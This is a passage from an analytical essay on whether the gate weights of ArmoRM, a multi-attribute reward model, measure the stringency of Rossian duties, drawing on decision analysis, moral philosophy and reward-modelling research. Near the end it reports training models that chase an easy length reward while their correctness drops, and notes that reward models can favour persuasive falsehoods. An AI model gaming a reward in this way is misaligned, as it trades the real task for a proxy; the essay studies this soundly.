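Calling the gate's output an average does not by itself count against it, because averages often do better than the people whose judgments they summarize. The classic evidence is Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), which used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their profiles on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's judgments from the test scores, without using the actual diagnoses. On average, the formulas correlated slightly better with the diagnoses than the psychologists did, at 0.31 against 0.28.

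Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported the same pattern in other tasks, such as predicting students' grades. Psychologists call the technique *judgmental bootstrapping*. The usual explanation is that people apply their own policy inconsistently, because they are tired or still thinking about the last case, while the formula applies that policy the same way every time.

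A gate is a formula of this kind, fitted to many judges at once. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that a linear formula with four attributes explains 73% of the variance in raters' helpfulness scores on HelpSteer. Part of the remaining variance presumably comes from inattention, which a reward model should not copy. In a check on 400 comparisons, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time, as one would expect if the majority's verdict contained less noise than each person's. Ross's method also lends the reply some support. He regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, and a careful average of such convictions might be the best available evidence of how stringent a duty is.

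However, Goldberg could show that the formulas were better than the judges only because he could check both against the patients' diagnoses. Dawes could likewise check predictions against the grades that students went on to get. There is no such record of the right answers for duty proper. When ArmoRM does well on a benchmark, its output matches choices that other judges made, which shows that it predicts judges well but not whether it improves on them.

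Some prompts have answers that can be checked. When GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed on reasoning questions, Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers, which matched the humans' verdicts more closely than GPT-4's. Nobody can settle in this way whether the novelist should have been given the candid answer. The nearest substitute is probably agreement among people who have thought hard about a case. GenEth relied on such agreement, but few of ArmoRM's labels come from anything like it.

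Dawes's other main finding is that formulas with random weights did about as well as the formulas fitted to the judges, provided that each factor counted in the right direction, and that equal weights did better still. On Goldberg's data the average correlations were 0.30 for random weights and 0.34 for equal ones. So the judges' value lay mainly in knowing which factors to look at and whether each counted for or against. This fits Ross's greater confidence in his list of duties than in any judgment of their relative weight, but it gives no reason to think that the weights a gate learns from judges contain much wisdom.

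These formulas also used the same weights for every case. They outperformed the judges by ignoring all of each judge's departures from the usual policy. Most of the departures by Goldberg's psychologists seem to have been mistakes. On Ross's account, some departures would be cases where a person noticed something that made a duty more or less pressing than usual. A gate keeps the departures that the prompt predicts and discards the others, whether they were mistakes or insights.

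### Whether moral disagreement is noise

Pooling is harmless in one situation even with hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the variation caused by hidden context is random and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the trained model ranks answers by their average value to people. Occasional misclicks by tired annotators might satisfy this condition, but a disagreement between two camps about candour doesn't, because it concerns particular answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of annotator disagreement, also separates random variation from systematic variation, such as differences between groups of annotators in how they interpret a text.

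The available evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is systematic. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Much of this disagreement is missing from the published version of HelpSteer2, which keeps only the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five for each answer (*HelpSteer2*, 2024). Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the full set of ratings and concluded that individual preferences explain most disagreements better than errors do. Reward models trained in the standard way nevertheless predicted a preference for one answer about as strongly on the divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

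More than 75% of this disagreement involved non-moral matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and it is reasonable to average people's tastes in length. But some of the disagreement is moral. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer is that there are none, and the other lists some. The annotators who disagreed about these answers may have understood both but held different views about how to treat animals.

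In Ji and colleagues' larger dataset, several crowdworkers judged each item. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Again, people seem to find it easier to recognise that a consideration is present, much as Ross thought, than to say how much it counts, which is what a gate weight is supposed to capture.

Developers could find out how much of the disagreement is noise by comparing each annotator's choices. An annotator whose choices are noisy will often choose differently when the same pair comes up again, while one with a settled preference for candour will tend to favour it for both the novel and the poem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions. ArmoRM's gate cannot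 use such information because its training treats every comparison as if it came from the same person.

Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that annotators share. Goldberg's formulas reproduced whatever misconceptions a psychologist applied consistently, and a gate does the same with misconceptions common among its annotators. If most annotators are too easily impressed by confident answers, another million comparisons will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

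## Whether a learned weight measures how much a duty matters

A gate weight is a coefficient in a fitted formula, so its size depends partly on the units of the attribute scores, on what else is in the formula and on how well each score separates the answers in the training data. On the Rossian reading, the weight on safety shows how stringent the duty not to harm is for a given prompt. These factors would affect that weight even if all the annotators had been wise and had agreed, so that pooling their choices lost nothing.

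### Units

In the earlier example, the gate's weights for the risky prompt were 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.2 for honesty and 0.6 for safety. With h, o and s for an answer's scores on these, the total is R = 0.2h + 0.2o + 0.6s. Now suppose the developers record safety from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. Each safety score becomes S = 10s, and the same total is

R = 0.2h + 0.2o + 0.06S.

These coefficients add up to 0.46, but a softmax produces weights that add up to 1. Dividing by 0.46 gives weights of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13, and a new total R* = R / 0.46. Dividing every total by the same positive number doesn't change the rankings. If β is also multiplied by 0.46, the predicted probabilities stay the same too. Answers A and B had totals of 0.62 and 0.78, which become about 1.35 and 1.70. With β reduced from 10 to 4.6, A's probability is still 0.17.

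Safety therefore has the largest weight on one scale and the smallest on the other, although the two models agree about every pair of answers. A weight of 0.6 does not by itself mean that safety matters most. It is part of an exchange rate, in which 0.1 points of safety make up for 0.3 points of helpfulness. That rate has no moral content until someone explains what a tenth of a point of safety is.

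ArmoRM, however, uses a single β for all prompts. For the harmless prompt, with weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the same change of scale requires β to fall only to 0.955 of its old value. No single β works for both prompts, so the rescaled model could keep every ranking but not every probability.

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options that differ in several ways, have known for decades that a criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it as well as on how much it matters. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. Fred cares most about even toasting, but Caroline points out that every toaster on the shortlist toasts evenly enough. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and price 30, because prices on the list differ by £12. The manual adds that safety may deserve a lower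 weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe.

The standard remedy is the *swing weight*, which compares the value of moving from the worst to the best score on one scale with the value of doing so on another. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, contrast this with asking people how important each criterion is, a question they consider inadequately defined. They report that students say they understand swing weights and then go back to judging importance alone. Their method places each criterion in a grid, with importance along one side and the range of variation along the other. Analysts used it to assess about 100 US Army bases for possible closure. A criterion that ranks higher on both counts must get more weight, but the grid's rules don't determine whether a very important criterion with little variation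 should outweigh a moderately important one with a lot.

Wang and colleagues rescaled all of ArmoRM's ratings to run from 0 to 1, which rules out the tenfold change above but doesn't give the same distance the same meaning on every scale. One point on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 becomes 0.25, and one point on UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10 becomes 0.11. Safety has only two ratings, so a minor privacy violation and instructions for a poison both get 0. For the weight on safety to measure stringency, the ends of its scale would need a fixed moral meaning, such as "the gravest harm an answer could do" and "no harm at all".

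Dividing each score by its standard deviation would not help either, because the standard deviation depends on which answers the dataset contains. In HelpSteer, the standard deviation is 0.99 for correctness ratings and 0.82 for complexity ratings. In its successor, *HelpSteer2*, whose answers come from stronger models, the values are 1.27 and 0.70. If scores were divided by these values, the weight on correctness relative to complexity would have to rise by half between the two datasets to express the same trade-off.

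Engineers face a related problem when they train language models on several rewards at once. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that changing the rewards' units can change how GRPO orders the answers, and proposes a version that is unaffected by units. *CorrGRPO* (2026) finds that a reward with a large scale can dominate how GRPO adjusts the size of its training signal, and removes this effect by using correlations instead of covariances.

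These methods stop a reward from dominating merely because its numbers are large, but they do not show which reward ought to count for more. *MatrixReward* (2026) scores answers against a list of criteria written for each query. It gives a criterion more weight when the current answers differ more on it, and less when it overlaps with other criteria. *MatrixReward* explicitly separates these weights from a criterion's importance, and combines them with importance weights that come from a judgment about the query, made when the criteria are written.

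A better reply is to measure stringency by an attribute's *contribution*, which is its weight multiplied by the difference in scores. In the risky example, safety contributes 0.24 in favour of B, honesty 0.02 in favour of B and helpfulness 0.10 in favour of A. Scoring safety from 0 to 10 changes these to 0.52, 0.04 and 0.22, which are in the same proportions. This also fits Ross's view that a promise binds more when more is at stake. But the gate then does not model stringency on its own, because the contribution depends just as much on the attribute heads and can differ between two pairs of answers to the same prompt.

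### Attributes that rise and fall together

Even with meaningful units, the data may not determine how much weight each attribute should have. Suppose that whenever one answer leads another on honesty by some amount Δ, it leads by the same amount on truthfulness. With weights g₁ and g₂, the two attributes together add

g₁Δ + g₂Δ = (g₁ + g₂)Δ

to the overall lead. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.01 and 0.39. The comparisons can fix the sum at 0.4, but they contain no information about how to divide it. The division then depends on where training happened to start. In the training rule given earlier, the push on an attribute's raw output is proportional to its current weight, so while both weights are rising, the larger one tends to pull further ahead. A developer who found 0.01 on honesty and concluded that honesty hardly matters would be mistaken.

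Real attributes overlap less than perfectly. Write the two leads as Δ₁ = m + e and Δ₂ = m − e, where m is their average and e is half the gap between them. The combined contribution is then

g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ = (g₁ + g₂)m + (g₁ − g₂)e.

Only e carries information about which attribute has more weight, and e is small when the attributes move together. If both leads have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between the weights in an ordinary linear fit is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the standard error of their sum.

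In HelpSteer, which supplied five of ArmoRM's attributes, Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2* it is 0.94. If one answer's leads over another on these two attributes correlate as strongly as the ratings do, the uncertainty about the difference is 3.5 times as large in the first dataset and nearly six times as large in the second. More data reduces the uncertainty, but the gate needs weights for each kind of prompt, and some kinds have few comparisons. A single prompt with four answers gives at most three independent differences in score, which is too few to determine 18 free weights, so the rest of the information has to come from prompts with similar features.

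Comparisons are also limited evidence. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that choices between two options identify a single overall reward, up to an added constant. To learn several rewards, its method lets people give four responses, including that the options are incomparable. Its guarantees weaken as the number of objectives grows, and beyond three they no longer guarantee anything. ArmoRM learns its attributes from ratings, but it still has to infer all their weights from choices between two options.

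The simplest solution is to add the weights of overlapping attributes and interpret only the sum. A combined weight of 0.4 on "honesty and truthfulness" may be well determined even when the separate weights are not. The manual similarly recommends combining two criteria that turn out to mean the same thing, because the analysis would otherwise count the same thing twice.

Developers could also build attributes that overlap less. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active for any answer, and uses GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. The features point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a developer can change one feature's weight without affecting answers where that feature is inactive, which makes the model easier to steer. However, two features with perpendicular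 directions can still be active in the same answers, and then the comparisons can't separate their weights any better than before.

Removing the overlap statistically would raise another problem for a follower of Ross. He traced the wrongness of lying partly to the injury it does, so a harmful lie ought to count against both honesty and safety. An honesty score with everything related to safety removed would measure only the part of honesty unrelated to harm, so its weight would not be the stringency of the duty Ross had in mind.

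### Scores that separate the answers

A weight can also be low because the score is unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, studied ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy, which they chose with GPT-4's help from a pool of 100. They took about 70,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and had the language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rate each answer on each rule. For every rule, they calculated its accuracy, meaning how often it gave the human-preferred answer the higher rating, and the *entropy* of its ratings:

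H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of answers with rating v. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy predicted people's choices less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined, each from ten data points, one per rule. The paper labels some of these figures as correlations between *negative* entropy and accuracy, which would mean that high-entropy rules are more accurate, the opposite of its main finding. The coefficients make sense only as correlations with entropy itself, since they would be positive with negative entropy.

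Li and colleagues then set each rule's weight in proportion to exp(−H/2), so one extra unit of entropy cuts a rule's weight by about 40%. The weights are the same for every prompt and need no training. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, ENCORE was right in 88.5% of cases. A gate like ArmoRM's, trained on the same ten scores, managed 86.0%, equal weights 85.5% and random weights 84.2%. Most of ENCORE's lead over the gate comes from one of the five tasks. The gate's small lead over equal weights is more telling, because learned weights that captured much about which rules matter when would probably have produced a larger gap.

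Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about Bradley-Terry training. Each pair of answers changes the weight on a rule in proportion to how much higher the rule rates the preferred answer than the other one. If the rule does not tend to rate preferred answers higher, these changes roughly cancel out, and a weight that starts near zero stays there. Li and colleagues call such a rule "maximally entropic", but the proof needs the rule to be uninformative about which answer is preferred. A rule could spread its ratings evenly over the whole scale and still rate the preferred answer higher every time.

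The theorem concerns weights that start near zero, whereas a softmax gate's weights must sum to one. Still, it helps explain how a grave duty could end up with little weight. Suppose nearly every answer in the training data respects privacy. The two answers in a pair then almost always have equal privacy scores, so very few pairs push the weight up. ENCORE's formula would instead give privacy a high weight, because ratings that are nearly all the same have low entropy. Neither method's weight depends on how bad a breach of privacy is.

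Rarity does most of its damage when the scores contain errors. If the privacy score were perfect, only the pairs that differed in privacy would bear on its weight, and the best-fitting weight could be large, though training might stop before reaching it. But suppose that random error in the score adds a difference with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pair, while a real breach makes a difference of one full point. In a linear fit, the error shrinks the weight by a factor of

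V / (V + 0.01),

where V is the variance of the real differences. A logistic fit behaves in roughly the same way. If breaches separate the answers in half of the pairs, V is 0.5 and the weight keeps 98% of its size. If they do so in one pair in a hundred, it keeps 50%, and in one pair in a thousand, 9%. The annotators could regard each breach as equally grave in all three cases.

The correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness similarly fell, from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* attributes the drop to the use of stronger models, whose answers were mostly coherent. People presumably cared no less about whether an answer made sense.

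A low weight on a criterion that hardly varies makes sense for the family with the toasters, because they will choose only from that shortlist. A reward model, however, has to score answers that nobody has written yet. A language model in training may begin to disclose private information in its answers, and a weight learned from answers that almost never did so would be too low to stop it. When options come up one at a time, the manual recommends fixed scales, whose endpoints are defined in advance rather than by the options at hand. ArmoRM's scales are fixed in this sense, but its weights come from whatever differences its training data happened to contain.

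### Synonyms for "beautiful"

Wang and colleagues give one example of ArmoRM's weights on its model card. The prompt asks for synonyms of the word "beautiful", and the answer is a list of nine words, including "handsome", "stunning" and "gorgeous". The card prints the three largest net coefficients, ignoring sign:

| Attribute | Net coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
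| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The negative coefficient on verbosity comes from the correction for length, and instruction following is reasonable to weigh. But code complexity has at least two and a half times the weight of instruction following, honesty, truthfulness or helpfulness, although neither the question nor the answer contains any code. This is not a plausible judgment about what matters in a list of synonyms.

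The attribute heads do better on this example. HelpSteer's raters gave the answer 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, on a scale of 0 to 4, and the heads predicted 2.8, 2.9 and 3.5. The heads were further off on complexity and verbosity, predicting 1.4 and 1.3 when the raters gave both a 2.

One explanation for the weight on code complexity is that the head is responding here to some other quality, such as richness of detail, that helps to predict which list people prefer. The head learned only from answers to programming tasks, so its score for a list of adjectives is an extrapolation. If this explanation is right, the attribute's name is misleading outside programming.

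The softmax suggests another explanation. With a single β for all prompts, the gate can't directly make predictions less confident when people's choices are hard to predict, but it can do so indirectly by moving weight to an attribute on which the answers hardly differ. Suppose two lists differ by 0.2 on helpfulness and tie on code complexity, and β is 10. With all the weight on helpfulness, the better list has a probability of 0.88 of being preferred. With 0.9 of the weight on code complexity, the probability drops to 0.55. The large weight would then reflect uncertainty about people's choices rather than anything about code. Similarly, a low weight on honesty could mean that annotators disagreed, not that they thought honesty unimportant.

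The card does not give enough information to choose between these explanations. If code complexity scores hardly vary among different answers to such questions, the second explanation is more likely. The example is also a single prompt, which Wang and colleagues describe as a random sample from HelpSteer's validation set, so it does not show how often ArmoRM's weights look this strange.

### Attribution and causal effect on ArmoRM

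Even when an attribute is sensible, its weight gives only its share in a sum, which can differ from the effect of changing the attribute. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models, Nadaf (2026) compares share and effect for the components of ArmoRM and of a Skywork model that outputs a single score. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and the outputs of these 64 components add up to the features from which the model calculates its score. *Attribution* measures how much each component adds to the score. *Patching* measures a component's causal effect on the score. Nadaf replaced the component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, reran the rest of the model and recorded how the score changed.

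The two methods ranked the components differently, which suggests that attribution is a poor guide to causal effect. On ArmoRM, the rank correlations were −0.28 for a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety, with an average of −0.03. On the Skywork model, the average was −0.26. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate when a late component changes, while everything after an early component depends on it.

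This is weak evidence about ArmoRM, since each correlation comes from one pair of answers. It is also not evidence about the gate, which Nadaf replaced with the plain average of the 19 attribute heads because the gate's weights change with the prompt.

In ArmoRM's weighted sum, the weight on honesty gives the effect on the reward of raising the honesty score alone. But nobody can edit an answer so that only its honesty score changes, because all 19 heads use the same features. Adding "I'm not sure about this" to an answer may raise its honesty and verbosity scores and lower its helpfulness score. The total effect depends on all of these changes, so making an answer more honest could lower the reward even when the weight on honesty is large.

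Nadaf also measured how similar ArmoRM's internal directions are for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so at least some of these qualities overlap heavily. They overlap more in the Skywork model, where the similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. Skywork's most important components are also nearly the same for every quality, while ArmoRM's differ more. This gives the defender some support, because training on separate attributes may have made ArmoRM's qualities somewhat more distinct.

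Other results point the other way but are weaker still. Pushing ArmoRM's features towards "confidence" raised the score by the same small amount as pushing them towards "hedging", although one would expect opposite effects. When Nadaf compared confident answers directly with hedged ones, ArmoRM favoured the confident ones. This is relevant to honesty, but the test had only two pairs, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 for a reliable conclusion.

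### Changes between prompts

The defender's most promising reply is to look at how a weight changes from one prompt to another, rather than at its size. If the units stay the same, whatever distorts the weight on safety may distort it equally for both prompts and cancel out in the comparison.

For units, this works, provided that one compares ratios. The ratio of two gate weights depends only on the gate's raw outputs:

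g_safety / g_help = exp(z_safety − z_help).

Scoring safety on a scale ten times as long lowers z_safety by ln 10, or about 2.3, for every prompt, so differences in z_safety between prompts stay the same. In the example, the ratio of safety to helpfulness is 3 for the risky prompt and 1/12 for the harmless one, a 36-fold difference. On the longer scale, the ratios are 0.3 and 1/120, which still differ 36-fold. The weight on safety alone, however, rises 12-fold from the harmless prompt to the risky one on the original scale and about 25-fold on the longer one.

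Ratios also remove the effect of weight placed on an irrelevant attribute such as code complexity. Overlapping attributes are harder to handle, because weight can move between honesty and truthfulness from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. Adding up the weights of overlapping attributes and comparing the total with another group's total mostly solves this.

Reliability can also change with the prompt, so it does not cancel out. Suppose that annotators regard a breach of safety as equally grave wherever it occurs, and that the safety score has the same random error as in the privacy example. Suppose also that one answer is safe and the other unsafe in half of the pairs on risky prompts, but in only one pair in a thousand on harmless prompts. The fitted weight keeps 98% of its size on the risky prompts and 9% on the harmless ones. It is therefore about 11 times as large on the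 risky prompts, although the duty is no more stringent there.

To rule this out, a developer could train gates on risky and harmless prompts where the answers differ in safety equally often and the safety head is equally accurate. If the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight still rose sharply on the risky prompts, it would be much more plausible that it rose because people think safety matters more there.

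## Whether a weighted sum can settle a conflict of duties

Even if the gate's weights measured how much honesty and safety matter for a given prompt, ArmoRM would still have to combine the weighted scores into a verdict, which it does by adding them. Because the weights are the same for every answer to a prompt, raising an answer's honesty score by 0.1 adds the same amount to its reward however kind or safe the answer is. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral considerations combine in this way.

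### The additive fallacy

Addition is attractive partly because, as *A dilemma for reasons additivity* points out, it explains why considerations seem to pull in different directions when people deliberate. It also supports the common method of testing whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue against the view that killing a patient is morally worse than letting the patient die. He described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

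Kagan (1988) objected to that conclusion in *The additive fallacy*. Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that Kagan held that such "contrast arguments" covertly assume additivity. If every factor adds a fixed amount, one pair of cases is enough to show how much a factor adds in every case. But if factors interact, the difference between killing and letting die could matter a great deal when comparing two doctors and not at all when comparing two murderers.

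ArmoRM avoids part of this problem. The drowning and hospital cases would be separate prompts, so the gate could give the difference almost no weight in one and a large weight in the other. For answers to the same prompt, though, the weights are fixed, so contrast arguments are always valid. Comparing two answers that differ only in their honesty scores shows how much a point of honesty adds to any answer to that prompt. The gate can account for interactions between an attribute and the prompt, but not between two attributes of the answer.

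### Convincing answers, true and false

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. Two answers correctly say no, and two wrongly say yes. In each pair, one answer scores 0.9 on persuasiveness and the other 0.3. Because the reader is more likely to act on a persuasive answer, annotators prefer the more persuasive of the accurate answers and the less persuasive of the inaccurate ones.

Write a for accuracy, p for persuasiveness, and g_a and g_p for their weights, so that

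R = g_a a + g_p p.

The accurate answers have equal accuracy scores, so the persuasive one leads by 0.9 g_p − 0.3 g_p = 0.6 g_p. The same is true of the inaccurate answers. The annotators' first preference requires g_p to be positive and their second requires it to be negative. All four answers reply to the same prompt, and a gate that reads only the prompt has to output a single value of g_p, so it cannot fit both preferences. A larger gate, more data or allowing negative weights would not help, nor would extra attributes on which the two answers in each pair have equal scores.

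As with divided annotators, training can only match the overall share of choices. If 80% of the pairs contain accurate answers, the model predicts the more persuasive answer with probability 0.8 in every pair, so it scores the convincing falsehood above the unconvincing one.

A large weight on accuracy would keep both falsehoods below the accurate answers. That protects the user only if the language model in training can produce an accurate answer. If all its attempts at a question are wrong, the most convincing one earns the most reward.

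### Redrawing the attributes

The way out is the same as in the bluffing game, where an attribute head could do the work instead of the gate. A persuasiveness head could already allow for accuracy, for example by giving the score

q = 0.5 + (a − 0.5) p.

The last column of the table adds accuracy and this adjusted score, each with a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Persuasiveness | Adjusted persuasiveness | Total |
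|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, persuasive | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Accurate, unpersuasive | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Inaccurate, unpersuasive | 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Inaccurate, persuasive | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Fixed positive weights now fit both preferences. Brown shows that this kind of repair is nearly always available. Brown's example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious, which has the same structure as the antibiotics case. Kant's view contradicts the naive rule that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values. But that rule is absurd anyway, because applying it to a fact and itself makes the fact worth twice its own value, which is possible only if every fact has a value of zero.

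The naive rule goes wrong by counting overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of X only as much of Y as X does not already contain:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

This rule leaves the values of whole outcomes almost unconstrained. Suppose the four answers in the table should be worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, from top to bottom. One can award 3 points for not being a persuasive falsehood, 2 for not being an unpersuasive falsehood, 0 for not being an unpersuasive truth and −2 for not being a persuasive truth. Each answer gets the points for the three descriptions that don't fit it. The persuasive truth gets 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, the persuasive falsehood gets 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and the other two also get their intended values.

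Brown concludes that additivity is a substantive claim only when at least some of the parts could exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. Redness can't exist on its own, because anything red is a particular shade of red. Persuasiveness is more like redness, since a persuasive answer is always accurate to some degree. If the heads are flexible enough, then, adding their outputs need not make the model much worse at predicting which answer people pick.

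It has more serious drawbacks if the weights are supposed to show how much each consideration matters. In the table, accuracy affects the total both directly and through the adjusted score. Correcting the persuasive falsehood raises its total by 0.95, and correcting the unpersuasive one raises its total by 0.65, although the weight on accuracy is 0.5 in both cases. The attributes also become harder to steer separately, because a developer who lowers the weight on persuasiveness to make answers less pushy will also weaken the penalty for errors.

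The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a more principled repair. On this view, a virtuous person's happiness is good because they are getting what they deserve, so desert is the basic value and happiness alone is not. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value, so if our values seem not to add up, we should reconsider which are basic.

Ross's list already gives one interaction an entry of its own. His duty of justice concerns happiness that does not match merit, which is Kant's interaction between happiness and virtue. A follower of Ross could treat the antibiotics case similarly. Nobody has a duty to be persuasive, and an attribute such as "leaves the reader with true beliefs" would explain both of the annotators' preferences. This is a good reply, because the new attribute has a clear meaning and counts only once. But it requires whoever draws up the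 list to foresee which interactions matter, and 19 attributes form 171 pairs.

### Reasons that count in their own direction

Dancy and other particularists hold that no finite formula, additive or otherwise, describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that this view, combined with holism about reasons, leaves particularists without a coherent notion of a reason.

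Berker divides morality into three levels: ordinary facts about an act, the reasons those facts provide for or against it, and the verdict. A *combinatorial function* takes the direction and weight of every reason and returns the verdict. Under holism, the reasons a fact provides depend on context, and particularists think nobody can codify how. If nobody can write down the combinatorial function either, the step from reasons to verdict is just as irregular as the step from facts to reasons.

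Berker compares this to a strange version of Newton's physics in which the pull of one body on another depends on every other body present, and the pulls combine differently in each arrangement. In ordinary Newtonian physics, each pull depends only on the two bodies' masses and positions, and the separate pulls add up. In the strange version, the claim that one body pulls another to the left would imply nothing about how the second would move if the two were alone, or if the first were taken away. Berker thinks that the claim "this reason counts in favour" becomes just as empty.

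Berker calls a function for combining reasons *quasi-additive* if every reason makes a discernible contribution in its own direction. Let r₁ and r₂ be the strengths of two reasons, with negative numbers for reasons against an act. The functions r₁ + r₂ and r₁³ + r₂ are quasi-additive, because a reason against always lowers the total. The function r₁² + r₂ is not, because if r₁ is −3, it adds 9 to the total. Nor is r₁ × r₂, because two reasons against of −2 and −3 produce a total of +6 in favour. Most possible functions are not quasi-additive, so Berker asks how particularists could know that theirs is, if they also say that it has no finite formula.

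Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a function can be quasi-additive without having a formula. Suppose that reasons add up in some situations, that reasons against count double in others, and that no finite rule separates the two kinds of situation. Reasons in favour of an action still count for it, and reasons against still count against it. Berker had anticipated such patchwork functions and offered a counterexample, in which two reasons add up except that 500 is subtracted from the total whenever the first has a strength of exactly 10. In that situation, a reason in favour in effect contributes −490. Lechler answers that this rules out some patchworks but not others, such as the one with doubling. Particularists also need not know the whole function. They can check that each reason counts in the right direction in the case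 before them, and take past cases where reasons did so as evidence about other cases.

Dancy openly denies quasi-additivity, which is a harder problem for Lechler. Dancy writes that a second reason on the same side may weaken the case instead of strengthening it. Lechler illustrates this with a choice between two bars, and I have added the numbers. Bar A has live music, which counts for it (+3), and bar B has none. The musicians at A are bad (−5), so the total for A is −2. Then we learn that they play folk music, which we don't much like (−1). But bad playing bothers us less in folk music, so it now counts as −2 instead of −5, and the total for A rises to 0 even though we have found another reason against going there.

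Lechler distinguishes the *direct* contribution of the folk music, here −1, from its *indirect* contribution through the other reason, here +3. Talk of reasons makes sense as long as direct contributions go in the right direction. Berker could accept this and say that the indirect effect belongs to the step from facts to reasons, before weighing begins. Dancy would not separate the steps so neatly, because he thinks people take in one consideration at a time and may revise earlier weights. Still, Lechler's defence seems to work only because the direct contributions behave much as they would in a sum.

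Berker reads Ross as adding up reasons whose weights vary with the circumstances, which also fairly describes a gated reward model. This reading mildly supports ArmoRM's final step, but the bar example counts against its gate. Bad playing and folk music are both features of the same option, and a gate that sets its weights before reading the options cannot reduce the weight of one because of the other. The gate fails in the antibiotics case for the same reason. The problem comes much more from fixing the weights too early than from adding, because if persuasiveness could count for an accurate answer and against an inaccurate one, the resulting contributions could be added.

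### Rewards that depend on a condition

Engineers have run into a similar problem when training language models on several rewards at once. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately before adding them. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

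The obvious remedy is to give length less weight. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not reliably increase the share. The model clearly began to write longer answers only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to pursue the easier reward almost regardless of the weights.

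They then used a design from earlier work in which an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. With both weights at 1, the two designs give these totals:

| Answer | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 |

No pair of weights on correctness and length can reproduce the last column, because brevity is worth one point in a correct answer and nothing in a wrong one. In Dancy's terms, correctness, which is a feature of the answer itself, is an enabler for brevity. GDPO's accuracy on AIME was 57.7% with the conditional reward, up from 53.1% without it, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model was right 55.4% of the time and over the limit 85.6% of the time. With the conditional reward, lowering the length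 weight now made answers steadily longer, as expected.

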